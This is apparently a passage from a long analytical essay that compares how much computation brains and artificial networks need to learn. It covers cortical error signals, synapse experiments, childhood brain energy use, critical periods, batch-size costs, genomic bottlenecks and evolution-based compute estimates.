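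Three other results suggest that the advantage might shrink in larger networks. In theory, target propagation should avoid the unwanted changes entirely, but it did worst on ImageNet in 2018. Its feedback connections were imperfect, so it didn't have the ideal targets that the theory assumes. Innocenti and colleagues proved that for one type of network, predictive coding turns into backpropagation when the layers are much wider than the network is deep, although the two diverged again during training in their experiments. A cortex with billions of neurons and perhaps a few dozen processing steps would be extremely wide relative to its depth. On the version of ImageNet with tiny images, Kerjan and colleagues got worse results when they forced the outputs towards their correct values than when they nudged them with a loss function designed for classification, though the loss function accounted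 for some of the gap.

Engineers could also get an advantage of this kind. According to Oliviers and colleagues, a rule with no unwanted changes is equivalent to natural gradient descent, a method that adjusts each step for how the weights interact. Engineers already use approximations of this method, but they often choose not to because the adjustment takes extra computation.

### Signals in the living cortex

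If the cortex uses detailed errors, individual neurons must receive signals about their own mistakes. These signals might arrive at the far dendrites of pyramidal neurons, which receive much of the feedback from other brain regions. In recent experiments described by O'Reilly, a sustained rise in voltage in these dendrites triggers rapid learning in the cortex's main output neurons. The same process is better understood in the hippocampus, where it can change synapses that were active several seconds earlier. So a cortical neuron can apparently receive its own teaching signal, separately from the input that makes it fire.

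That does not establish that the signal is an error. O'Reilly notes that the source of the signal in the cortex is still unclear. He thinks this kind of learning quickly adjusts output neurons instead of training the whole network. In the hippocampus, its effects are usually temporary.

In some theories, bursts of several spikes in quick succession carry the error. Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the overall rate of spiking events carries a neuron's activity forward, while the share of those events that are bursts carries the error back. Feedback to the far dendrites makes bursts more likely. A synapse grows stronger when bursts are more common than usual and weaker when they are rarer. This would let a neuron send both signals at once and represent negative errors.

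In O'Reilly's theory, the error is the change in a neuron's activity from prediction to outcome. He suggests that the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain, receives the prediction through many weak connections from higher areas of the cortex. A few very strong connections from lower areas supply the outcome, in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar sends both back to the cortex, one after the other.

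In 2026, Jang and colleagues tested an unusual prediction the theory makes about synapses, using connected neurons kept alive outside the brain. They made the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire at 25 or 50 spikes per second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100 milliseconds. After ten repetitions, synapses had strengthened if the rate rose and weakened if it fell. They showed no net change if the rate stayed the same, even at 50 spikes per second.

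Those results are hard to explain with the traditional Hebbian account, in which more joint activity makes a synapse stronger. The constant rate of 50 produced the most activity but no strengthening, and the rising and falling patterns contained the same number of spikes but had opposite effects. O'Reilly explains this by competition between two enzymes, one that responds quickly to calcium and strengthens the synapse, and another that responds slowly and weakens it.

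So synapses can change in the direction that O'Reilly's version of gradient descent requires. But the experimenters controlled the firing rates, so the result doesn't show that a living cortex produces the right changes in firing rate in the right neurons. The rates were also high. A neuron in the experiment fired about 7 or 8 times in a 200-millisecond cycle with a changing rate, whereas a cortical neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per second would average about 0.14 spikes in that time. Most neurons wouldn't fire in a typical cycle, so the change in a single neuron's activity would be a very noisy estimate of its error. The brain could average over many neurons and many cycles, but averaging over cycles takes extra experience.

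O'Reilly concludes that only his theory has adequate support from mathematics, brain circuits and the chemistry of synapses. He argues partly that the cortex must approximate backpropagation because no other method has trained highly capable networks. This argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers have put far more effort into backpropagation than into any rival, and the brain may start with advantages that make a less precise rule good enough.

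Brain scans offer another, less direct comparison. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares the activity of small image networks with human brain activity for several learning rules, including backpropagation, feedback alignment and predictive coding. At high evaluation resolution, networks with random weights resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more than networks trained by backpropagation did. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training with any of the rules reduced the resemblance, but predictive coding reduced it less than backpropagation did. A rule could therefore score well merely by changing the early layers less, so these comparisons don't reveal much about how V1 learns.

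The cortex probably follows something like a gradient. It has the necessary feedback connections, at least some of its synapses respond to changes in activity with the right sign, and networks without detailed error signals have done badly on hard tasks. How accurately it follows that gradient is much less certain, because nobody has compared a cortical neuron's weight changes with the exact gradient for a task the animal was learning.

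### From graphics chips to neurons

On a graphics chip, a learning rule can do worse than backpropagation because it takes more computation per example or because it produces worse weight changes. Only the second problem clearly applies to a brain.

The estimate of the brain's lifetime computation already includes any settling, so multiplying it by 7, 14 or 100 would count the same activity twice. Millidge and colleagues give a different reason to ignore the extra computation from settling, that a brain's neurons all update at once. But parallel hardware spreads the same operations across more parts without reducing their number.

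Time is a stricter limit. At 10 milliseconds per round, the 100 to 200 rounds that Millidge and colleagues used would take one or two seconds, but ten rounds would take 100 milliseconds, which fits in the second half of O'Reilly's cycle. The recent results make it more plausible that a brain could learn by settling. But Innocenti and colleagues found that the problem the neurons solve while settling gets harder as networks get deeper and as training continues, and they argue that this doesn't depend on the hardware.

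The promised benefits of local rules also mostly concern hardware. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists less communication between layers, parallel updates to all layers and possibly lower energy use on suitable chips. These could be good reasons for a brain to use a local rule, but none of them reduces the FLOP needed. Even the hardware advantage is unproven for predictive coding, since Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a physical device could carry out their settling procedure efficiently.

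By contrast, a learning rule that changes synapses in the wrong direction in a simulation, as random feedback can, would do the same in living tissue. The ImageNet failures of 2018 are therefore evidence against the simplest forms of feedback alignment and target propagation as complete accounts of how the cortex learns, though they can't show how those rules would perform with a brain's other advantages.

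### A poor gradient or a nearly exact one

Suppose a brain needs s times as many examples as it would with exact gradients. If each example takes the same amount of computation, an otherwise identical machine with exact gradients needs 1/s of the brain's computation. The learning rule therefore contributes a factor of 1/s to the efficiency multiplier.

| Quality of the brain's rule | s | Effect on the multiplier |
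|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 1,000 | × 0.001 |
| Pieter Roelfsema's estimate for his attention-based rule | 2 to 3 | × 0.33 to 0.5 |
| Nearly exact | 1 | × 1 |
| Better than backpropagation | 0.5 | × 2 |

The top and bottom rows are illustrative, not measured. Kerjan and colleagues' result is compatible with an s near 1, because their network did almost as well as one trained with backpropagation for the same number of passes through the data. The brain has noisier signals and probably less accurate feedback, so its s is likely to be higher. An s between 1 and 10 seems a reasonable guess, which would divide the multiplier by at most ten.

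If the cortex's gradient is nearly exact, engineers would lose what looked like one of their clearest advantages, and the learning rule would give no reason to expect a multiplier below 1. The case for a high multiplier would be unaffected. If prospective configuration works as well in a cortex as in networks of 20 neurons, the learning rule would raise the multiplier.

A very poor gradient would lower the multiplier less than the table suggests. A person has about 5 billion cycles of 200 milliseconds in 1e9 seconds. If s were 1,000, the brain would learn only as much from those cycles as from 5 million cycles with exact gradients. Since people still become competent adults, the brain's other advantages, such as what it starts with or how it chooses and reuses its experience, would then have to be very large. A machine would need those advantages as well as exact gradients to reach a multiplier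 of 0.001, and a network that starts from random weights could still need more computation than a brain.

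## Learning in one body, in one stream: the limits set by development

A child has to breathe, eat, walk and avoid traffic while its brain is still developing, whereas a network does nothing useful until its training is well advanced. Children also get only one stream of experience, find some things harder to learn as they age, and can't have their knowledge copied. Most of these limits make the learner lose time or knowledge rather than use more computation, so they lower the multiplier less than they might seem to. Learning from one moment at a time can even save computation.

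### The energy budget of a growing brain

The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in early childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined PET measurements of the brain's glucose uptake with MRI measurements of its size, and compared the brain's glucose use with the energy a child's body uses at rest and over a whole day.

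| Brain's share of the body's energy | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| At rest, at birth | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| At rest, childhood peak | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Whole day, at birth | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Whole day, childhood peak | 43.3% | 43.8% |

A child's brain uses the most glucose at around age five, when it uses twice as much as an adult's, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). The body grows most slowly at about the same age, and growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. Kuzawa and colleagues think this supports an old idea in anthropology, that children grow slowly because their brains leave little energy for anything else.

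Later evidence supports the timing better than the explanation. In *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) measured blood flow to the brain, which closely follows glucose use, in 82 people and found a peak at 5.6 years. But among the 42 children in the sample, those with more blood flow for their age were no thinner. Older estimates, cited in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, put the brain's share of resting energy use at 87% in newborns and 44% at age five. The 2014 figures are probably more reliable, since they come from measured glucose uptake and the blood-flow study found a peak at nearly the same age.

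If a child's brain performs as many operations per joule as an adult's, the lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP is slightly too low. Suppose the brain uses energy at twice the adult rate for the first 10 years and at the adult rate for the next 22. The total then rises by about 31%, and the multiplier falls by about a quarter. This correction is small compared with the 10,000-fold uncertainty in the brain's computing rate. Some of the extra energy must also go into building tissue rather than computing, which makes the correction smaller still.

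The total also includes operations that keep the child alive, such as controlling breathing and balance. A machine doesn't need these to match an adult's intellectual abilities, which is a reason for a lower multiplier. But it is hard to say how much lower, because much of the computation used for seeing, moving and eating also helps the child learn.

### Building too many synapses and removing them

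Engineers usually fix a network's wiring before training starts, whereas a brain learns while it is still growing. In TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that there is no point at which development stops and learning begins. Genes guide the early wiring but can specify only so much, and neuronal activity gradually plays a larger role.

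Activity shapes the wiring partly by determining which synapses survive. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, in brain tissue from people who died at ages from newborn to 91. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control, children had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite as adults. The surplus shrank from puberty onwards and disappeared only at about age 30. The evidence for such a late end is thin because few brains from young adults were available, though an influential earlier study had only one brain from someone between the ages of 15 and 32.

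This process seems to have become longer in humans. Genes involved in synapses are most active at about age five in the human prefrontal cortex, but before age one in that of chimpanzees and macaques, according to *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques*. The number of synapses in humans may peak sooner, between 1 and 2.5 years of age, according to *Development of the basic architecture of neocortical circuitry in the human fetus*.

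In Carlsmith's estimate, two or three times as many synapses would mean two or three times the computation at the same firing rate. The surplus synapses probably also account for much of the extra glucose use, so correcting the lifetime total for both would count some of the same computation twice.

The surplus synapses might be worth the energy they use. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models need less data to reach a given loss. A child's brain with extra synapses might similarly learn more from each experience, then save energy by removing the connections it doesn't need, but this is only an analogy. Surplus synapses can't be essential for learning in general, because *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found that synapse density in the mouse cortex kept rising over the first months of life, with no sign of the later fall found in primates.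 Either way, engineers can start with an oversized network and remove connections if that helps.

### Sensitive periods

A sensitive period, or critical period, is a stretch of development when a certain kind of experience has an unusually large and lasting effect. Language is the most familiar human example. *Study protocol*, which describes a planned brain-imaging project, notes that adults learn a second language faster than children at first, but children more often reach the level of a native speaker. It cites a large study in which people who started after about 17 ended up with a much worse grasp of grammar. Researchers don't agree on when the period ends. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* lists proposed limits of 12, 15, 16 and 18 years, with limits as early as 12 months for the sounds of a language.

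Artificial networks can show something similar. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, 2017) found that a temporary defect in the training images did lasting damage if it came early in training. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm, since it leaves their fine detail intact. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behaviour in networks without nonlinear operations, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the details of one design.

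The damage is largely reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The step size of gradient descent started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% after each pass through the data, reaching about 0.005 after 100 passes. A network trained on blurry images for those 100 passes could therefore change only slowly once it was switched to clear ones, and even 160 further passes didn't fully undo the damage. Resetting the step size to 0.1 at the switch undid nearly all of it.

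Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, asked whether a language model loses the ability to learn a second language once it has learned a first. They trained models on one language, such as German, and then on another, such as English. The models learned the second language about as well as models that had met both from the start, or better. But they forgot the first, which adults who emigrate don't usually do. (Children can: Korean-born adoptees in France had no recognition of Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.)

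Constantinescu and colleagues deliberately produced both human effects by adding a penalty, when training on the second language began, for changing the parameters that had mattered most for the first. The models then kept more of their first language and learned the second less easily. This is weak evidence that biological maturation closes the human window, since learning a first language didn't by itself close it in the models. It also suggests that the window might close in a brain because a learner that meets data in sequence and can't revisit it needs some protection against forgetting.

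An engineer can restore a network's ability to change by resetting one number, but a brain's apparently can't be restored this way. This matters little for the multiplier, because most children hear a language and see clear images at the right age, and so by adulthood have the abilities that the multiplier compares. The end of these critical periods mainly limits what they can learn afterwards.

### Knowledge that dies with its owner

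Every newborn has to learn to speak, count and read from scratch, however skilled the parents are. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, traces this to a difference in hardware. Digital computers are built so precisely that the same program runs identically on any of them, so a trained network can outlast the machine it runs on. Hinton describes an alternative, mortal computation, in which a learner uses the quirks of one piece of analog hardware. The connection strengths it learns would be useless on any other hardware, so its knowledge is lost when that hardware fails.

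A mortal learner can still pass on knowledge if a younger one imitates its outputs, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Someone who listened continuously to speech at 200 words per minute for 1e9 seconds would hear about 3.3 billion words, or one for roughly every 50 of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Copying GPT-3 transfers all of those parameters exactly.

A mortal learner's program can't be copied to millions of devices, but in return the learner may use far less energy, according to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023). It may need more computation to learn, however. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm partly for hardware whose exact properties are unknown, and TechTalks reports that it took 60 passes to learn handwritten digits about as well as backpropagation did in 20. The forward-forward algorithm uses roughly 8 FLOP per weight for each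 example, compared with 6 for backpropagation, so it needed about four times as much computation. A larger step size reduced the number of passes to 40.

Identical copies of a digital network can also learn together. Engineers put the copies on thousands of chips, give each one different data, average the resulting gradients and make the same change to every copy. Two people can't do this, because their brains have no matching synapses to average. Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and concludes that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

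Pooling gradients across many copies explains well how one model can know so much, but it doesn't show that the model learns more per operation. A thousand copies reading for a day perform a thousand times as many operations as one copy. Pooling saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

The efficiency multiplier compares one training run with one childhood, so it leaves out the computation saved by copying a finished model. Suppose training takes 1e27 FLOP and the multiplier is 1,000, so that one childhood takes 1e24 FLOP. A thousand people then need 1e27 FLOP to grow up, the same amount needed to train one model that can be copied a thousand times, although the copies all have the same skills.

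### The extra computation in a large batch

Training many copies at once takes more computation in total because averaging gradients over more examples has diminishing returns. The gradient from a single example is a noisy estimate of the direction that would help on all examples, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise. Once the average is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation for each step but hardly improves the step.

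McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the exchange rate. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a certain level of performance and E the number of examples processed on the way. S_min is the fewest steps that would be enough with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that would be enough with tiny ones. Then

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1.

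The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min ÷ S_min. Since E is the batch size B times the number of steps, the formula can be rearranged to give the extra data directly:

E ÷ E_min = 1 + B ÷ B_crit.

Each example takes the same amount of computation, so the computation rises by the same factor. If a task needs at least 100 million examples and at least 10,000 steps, its critical batch size is 10,000.

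| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Computation compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 1.0001 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 2 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion | 11 |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 900 and takes only 10% more computation. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum computation. Raising the batch size from there to 100,000 cuts the number of steps by less than half and takes 5.5 times as much computation.

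McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on tasks from handwritten digits to video games, and it fitted most training runs well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for the five-on-five version of Dota 2. It usually grew tenfold or more during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. The derivation assumes a well-chosen step size and covers only a single training step, so a simple measurement of the noise predicts the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten.

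A brain that changes its synapses after each moment has, in effect, a batch size of one, so it avoids the extra computation that large batches require. This halves the computation it needs compared with a machine that trains at its critical batch size, and so doubles the multiplier. An engineer might accept a larger penalty to finish training sooner, or could avoid most of it by using smaller batches and waiting longer.

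The brain may not get the full benefit of a batch of one. Each step has to be small enough for the noise to average out over many steps. In the example above, the best step is about a ten-thousandth of the best step for a huge batch, which may be too small for the brain's coarse synapses. The formula also assumes independent examples, but a child who looks at a cup for ten seconds gets fifty 200-millisecond cycles of almost the same picture. The child would probably learn more about cups from seeing fifty different cups.

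### Does the order of experience help?

Engineers usually shuffle their training data to avoid that kind of repetition. Shuffling also stops a network from forgetting one topic while it learns the next. Children's experience isn't shuffled. They hear about a dog while looking at it, and meet easy words before hard ones. If the order teaches something, a brain could learn more from the same experience than a network that gets it shuffled.

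*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that the order of training examples can affect what a network learns. Every update changes the network, and so changes the gradient that the next example produces. If 10,000 of these side effects all push in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 times the effect of one, but if they push in random directions, they typically add up to only about 100 times, the square root of 10,000. Shuffling the examples makes the side effects mostly cancel out.

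LeDoux tested this on a problem in modular arithmetic, using remainders after division by 9,973. The networks trained on 0.3% of all possible inputs. With a new random order on every pass, a network got 0.30% of the test questions right after 5,000 passes. Two networks trained on the same examples in fixed orders got 99.5% right after 487 and 659 passes. One of the fixed orders was random but repeated on every pass. A deliberately unhelpful order prevented learning altogether.

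That is at least a sevenfold reduction in computation, and the shuffled network never learned the task. But the result comes from one preprint by an independent researcher, on a problem with an unusually regular solution. LeDoux suspects that the order of experience is the main reason children need so much less language than models do. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because the networks went through the same sequence hundreds of times, whereas a child lives through each day once, even if the brain later replays parts of it.

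On more ordinary tasks, the gains look smaller. LeDoux cites thousands of experiments by Wu and colleagues (2021), in which moving from easy to hard examples helped only marginally when the data were clean and training ran to completion. He also cites a method by Lu and colleagues (2022) that uses earlier gradients to pick a better order and speeds up learning on photographs and text. Order can also do harm. Pawlak's networks ended up worse if they first trained on only 1,000 of the photographs, at least until he reset the step size. Constantinescu and colleagues' models lost their first language when trained on the two languages one after the other.

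So a natural order of experience gives little reason to raise the multiplier much. Choosing what to experience might be a better reason. A child who examines a puzzling toy and ignores a familiar one spends less time on things already learned, so the child would need less experience and computation. LeDoux's experiment can't measure how much less, because every network in it learned from the same fixed set of examples.

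## What a genome can pass on, and who pays for it

The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP counts only computation after birth, so it leaves out the natural selection that shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules. This may be partly why human learning appears to need so little computation.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, so neither has had time to learn much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

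Natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one has 98% of its adult abilities at birth and the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species survive that month. Learning becomes worthwhile when the world changes within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

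Humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so spiders are poor evidence about how people learn algebra. Zador answers that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that nobody has found a principle in the human brain that a mouse's lacks. Language and reasoning may therefore be a small addition to a very old foundation. But the same facts also fit a general mammalian learning algorithm that needed only a bigger brain and a culture to learn from.

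### Why a genome can't list the weights

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to store, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 1e11 takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is roughly 1e11. Naming the target of each of 1e14 synapses would therefore take 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Recording the strength of each synapse would take even more, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

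The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. Its 302 neurons allow only about 91,000 possible connections, and its genome holds about 2e8 bits.

A human genome has to contain rules instead. The rule "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times. The rules can also govern learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses a small set of rules for changing connections to adapt a large network.

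Zador calls the limit a genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps. A genome too small to record details specific to one environment may keep only what is useful in many. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could apparently have given us a bigger one. This comparison only weakly supports his suspicion, because a longer genome doesn't necessarily contain more instructions for wiring a brain.

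### Squeezing a trained network through a small one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label, ten bits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

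The large network trains briefly on its task, and the small one then learns to reproduce the resulting weights. Because the small network can't memorize them, it produces an approximation, which becomes the large network's next starting point. After many rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues measured how well the large network performed with weights generated by the small one and no further training.

| Task | Compression | Performance at the start | After ordinary training |
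|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500 times | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | close to the trained score | – |

Random weights score 10% on the digits and the photographs. A few thousand numbers can encode most of a skill that ordinarily takes hundreds of thousands of weights. The generated weights are also repetitive. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), 7 of 80 components were enough to rebuild a matrix of 6,400 generated weights with 90% fidelity.

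Some of what passed through the bottleneck helped with new tasks. Training on house numbers normally took about 20 passes through the data, but only one if the network started with weights from the photograph task. The compressed weights worked as well as a full copy with 92 times as many numbers. The simulated cheetah adapted faster to stronger gravity if its weights had been compressed, because uncompressed networks had often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. But weights from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognize clothing.

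On the photographs, the compressed networks started higher than random networks but then improved at the same rate as random networks that had reached the same level. This result matters most for the multiplier, and it is disappointing because the compressed networks had inherited a head start but not a better way of learning.

The compression is also modest compared with the brain's factor of 600,000, perhaps partly because the networks were small. The labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks can be compressed more. A more basic difference is that the small network learns from the large one's already trained weights, which amounts to inheriting what a parent learned, something animals can't do.

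### Inheriting a starting point

A simulation can separate evolution from learning by letting offspring inherit only what their parents started with. In one such simulation, every network first trains briefly on the task, and those that score best afterwards are the most likely to reproduce. Their offspring inherit the parent's weights from before that training, with a little random noise. Selection then favours networks that learn well, whether or not they perform well before training. Biologists call the effect of learning on the course of evolution the Baldwin effect.

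The task was to associate things with their attributes, such as a canary with flying. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at it before training than the first generation, but they learned it in 148 passes instead of 1,597. On a second task, balancing a pole, evolved networks were as bad as random ones before training, although their pushes matched those of successful networks more often than chance.

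This is the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found, so a genome could in principle supply a head start, faster learning or both. It is unclear how much of the elevenfold gain comes from useful structure. The first networks had small weights, between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4,000 rounds of noise alone would spread them over a much wider range. Networks of this type often learn faster from larger starting weights. In a related result, when Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled their generated weights, the network began at chance but still learned the digits markedly faster than usual.

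Both experiments also show how much computation it can take to find a good inheritance. For the digits, the search used 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million in total, compared with 1.2 million for training the large network from scratch. In the simulated evolution, if every generation had 100 networks and each trained for 100 passes, the total was 40 million passes. Each descendant saves about 1,450 passes, so the search reduces total computation only after roughly 28,000 descendants have used the result.

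### How much evolution computed

Cotra's estimate for the real search multiplies a time by a rate. She rounds the 6e8 years since the first neurons to 1e16 seconds. For the rate, she assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that around 1e21 such animals were alive at any time. If each performs 1e4 FLOP/s:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 s = 1e41 FLOP.

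Today's 7 billion people add about 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25, but there were far fewer people for almost all of that time.

The calculation covers only nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for those nervous systems to sense and act on. Whether this matters depends on how detailed that world has to be, and nobody knows the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. If the simulated world got 4e24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the worms' neurons use, then spread over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, that would be about 8e11 FLOP/s for every patch of 10 metres by 10, roughly enough to run a simple video game on each. But it would be only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s for its surroundings would raise the total to about 1e48 FLOP.

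Other considerations make 1e41 look too high. Cotra notes that the food supply set the size of animal populations, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also strongly influenced which animals reproduced, and engineers could design tests that depend less on it. If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP/s, training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If engineers were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

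So 1e41 is at best a rough upper bound, and a less reliable one because it leaves out the environment. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast.

### Three ways to charge for it

Suppose a machine needs 1e27 FLOP to reach adult ability, and engineers could rebuild everything useful in a newborn's brain using 1e26 FLOP. The second figure is invented, since nobody has measured it.

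| What to add to the brain's 1e24 FLOP | Amount | Machine's computation ÷ brain's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
| All of evolution | 1e41 | 0.00000000000001 |
| The cost of rebuilding the priors | 1e26 | about 10 |

By definition, the efficiency multiplier adds nothing to the brain's total for the computation evolution did. This is fairer than it looks, because the figure for a training run also leaves out decades of failed experiments and all the thinking researchers did before it.

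Counting all of evolution's computation as part of a brain's learning is hard to defend when comparing learners, because the same history produced every living brain and nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP took place in creatures like worms. Even divided among 7 billion people, the total comes to 1.4e31 FLOP each, about 14 million times the computation of a childhood. The full figure is an estimate of how much computation it would take to start from almost nothing with a method no better than natural selection.

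Counting the computation needed to rebuild the priors is more useful because it explains where a high multiplier comes from. In the example, the machine needs 1,000 times a childhood's computation, but only 10 times what a brain would need if it had to obtain its own priors first. Missing priors then account for a factor of about 100, which engineers could reduce without improving the learning algorithm. The multiplier for a forecast is still 1,000 until they do.

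### Four ways to get the priors

Engineers can design some priors by hand. The best example is the convolutional network, which assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Connecting every pixel of a 32-by-32 image to every unit in an equally large layer takes about a million weights. A convolutional layer of the same size can use just nine, repeated at every position. Building this rule into a network takes a few lines of code and almost no computation, but people had to devise it first.

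Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, prefers searching for innate structure to coding it by hand. He draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. He thinks the lesson counts only against innate structure that people write by hand. A program can instead search for that structure with an inner loop that trains a network and an outer loop that adjusts the network's starting weights and learning rule.

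Grimmer also works out what evolution's outer loop would have been searching for. Suppose every failure during childhood carries some chance of death. The chance of surviving is the product of the chances at each moment, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(chance of surviving childhood) = sum over all moments of log(chance of surviving that moment).

Selection then favors doing well throughout childhood, not just at the end. If the model is roughly right, evolution selected some of a baby's priors because they kept toddlers alive, and a machine that only needs adult abilities can do without them. However, *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that evolutionary methods haven't yet become a systematic way of discovering powerful architectures.

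A third route is to let the network catch up by training it for longer. Zador suggests that ordinary network training could be called "supervised evolution", because it has to cover both evolution and childhood learning. After training, engineers can pass on far more than a genome could. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of GPT-3 is 350 gigabytes, over 450 times the size of the human genome, and a new model can start with all of those parameters.

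Finally, a network can pick up some human priors from text, because people's writing reflects how they divide the world into objects, what they notice and what they take to cause what. The network doesn't have to repeat the evolution that produced those priors, and the training run's FLOP count doesn't include the computation in the writers' brains either. But text is probably a poor source for the knowledge people use without thinking, such as how to keep their balance, because they seldom write it down. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that reasoning is a thin layer over a billion years of mostly unconscious skill at sensing and moving.

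Grimmer calculates that a chain of parents and children going back 100,000 years, each hearing 20,000 words a day, would have heard about 730 billion words, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. He calls the match a remarkable coincidence, and it is probably no more than that. Natural selection kept none of those words. It acted only through who survived and had children, which conveys far less information than a gradient for every token.

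### Does the genome correspond to the code or to the trained network?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train and run an AI system. In his analogy, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to running the trained model. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, not to any part of the training run.

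On the opposing view, evolution corresponds to the training run. An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches for and finds an inner algorithm that is itself an intelligent learner. Most of the design comes from this search, and people may have little idea how the inner algorithm works.

The two views imply very different amounts of computation. If people write the learning algorithm, developing it mostly takes their time and some small experiments. If a search has to find it, each trial may involve running a candidate long enough to see how well it learns. When each trial runs for a full childhood, at 1e24 FLOP, a million trials take 1e30 FLOP.

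Byrnes argues that automated search is best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles. He adds that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. AlphaStar's learning algorithm had many parts, but its designers wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

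GPT-3 is a possible counterexample. Gradient descent gave it the ability, in a sense, to learn from its input in its early layers and apply what it has learned in later ones. Byrnes acknowledges this but doubts that such learning is enough for human-level intelligence.

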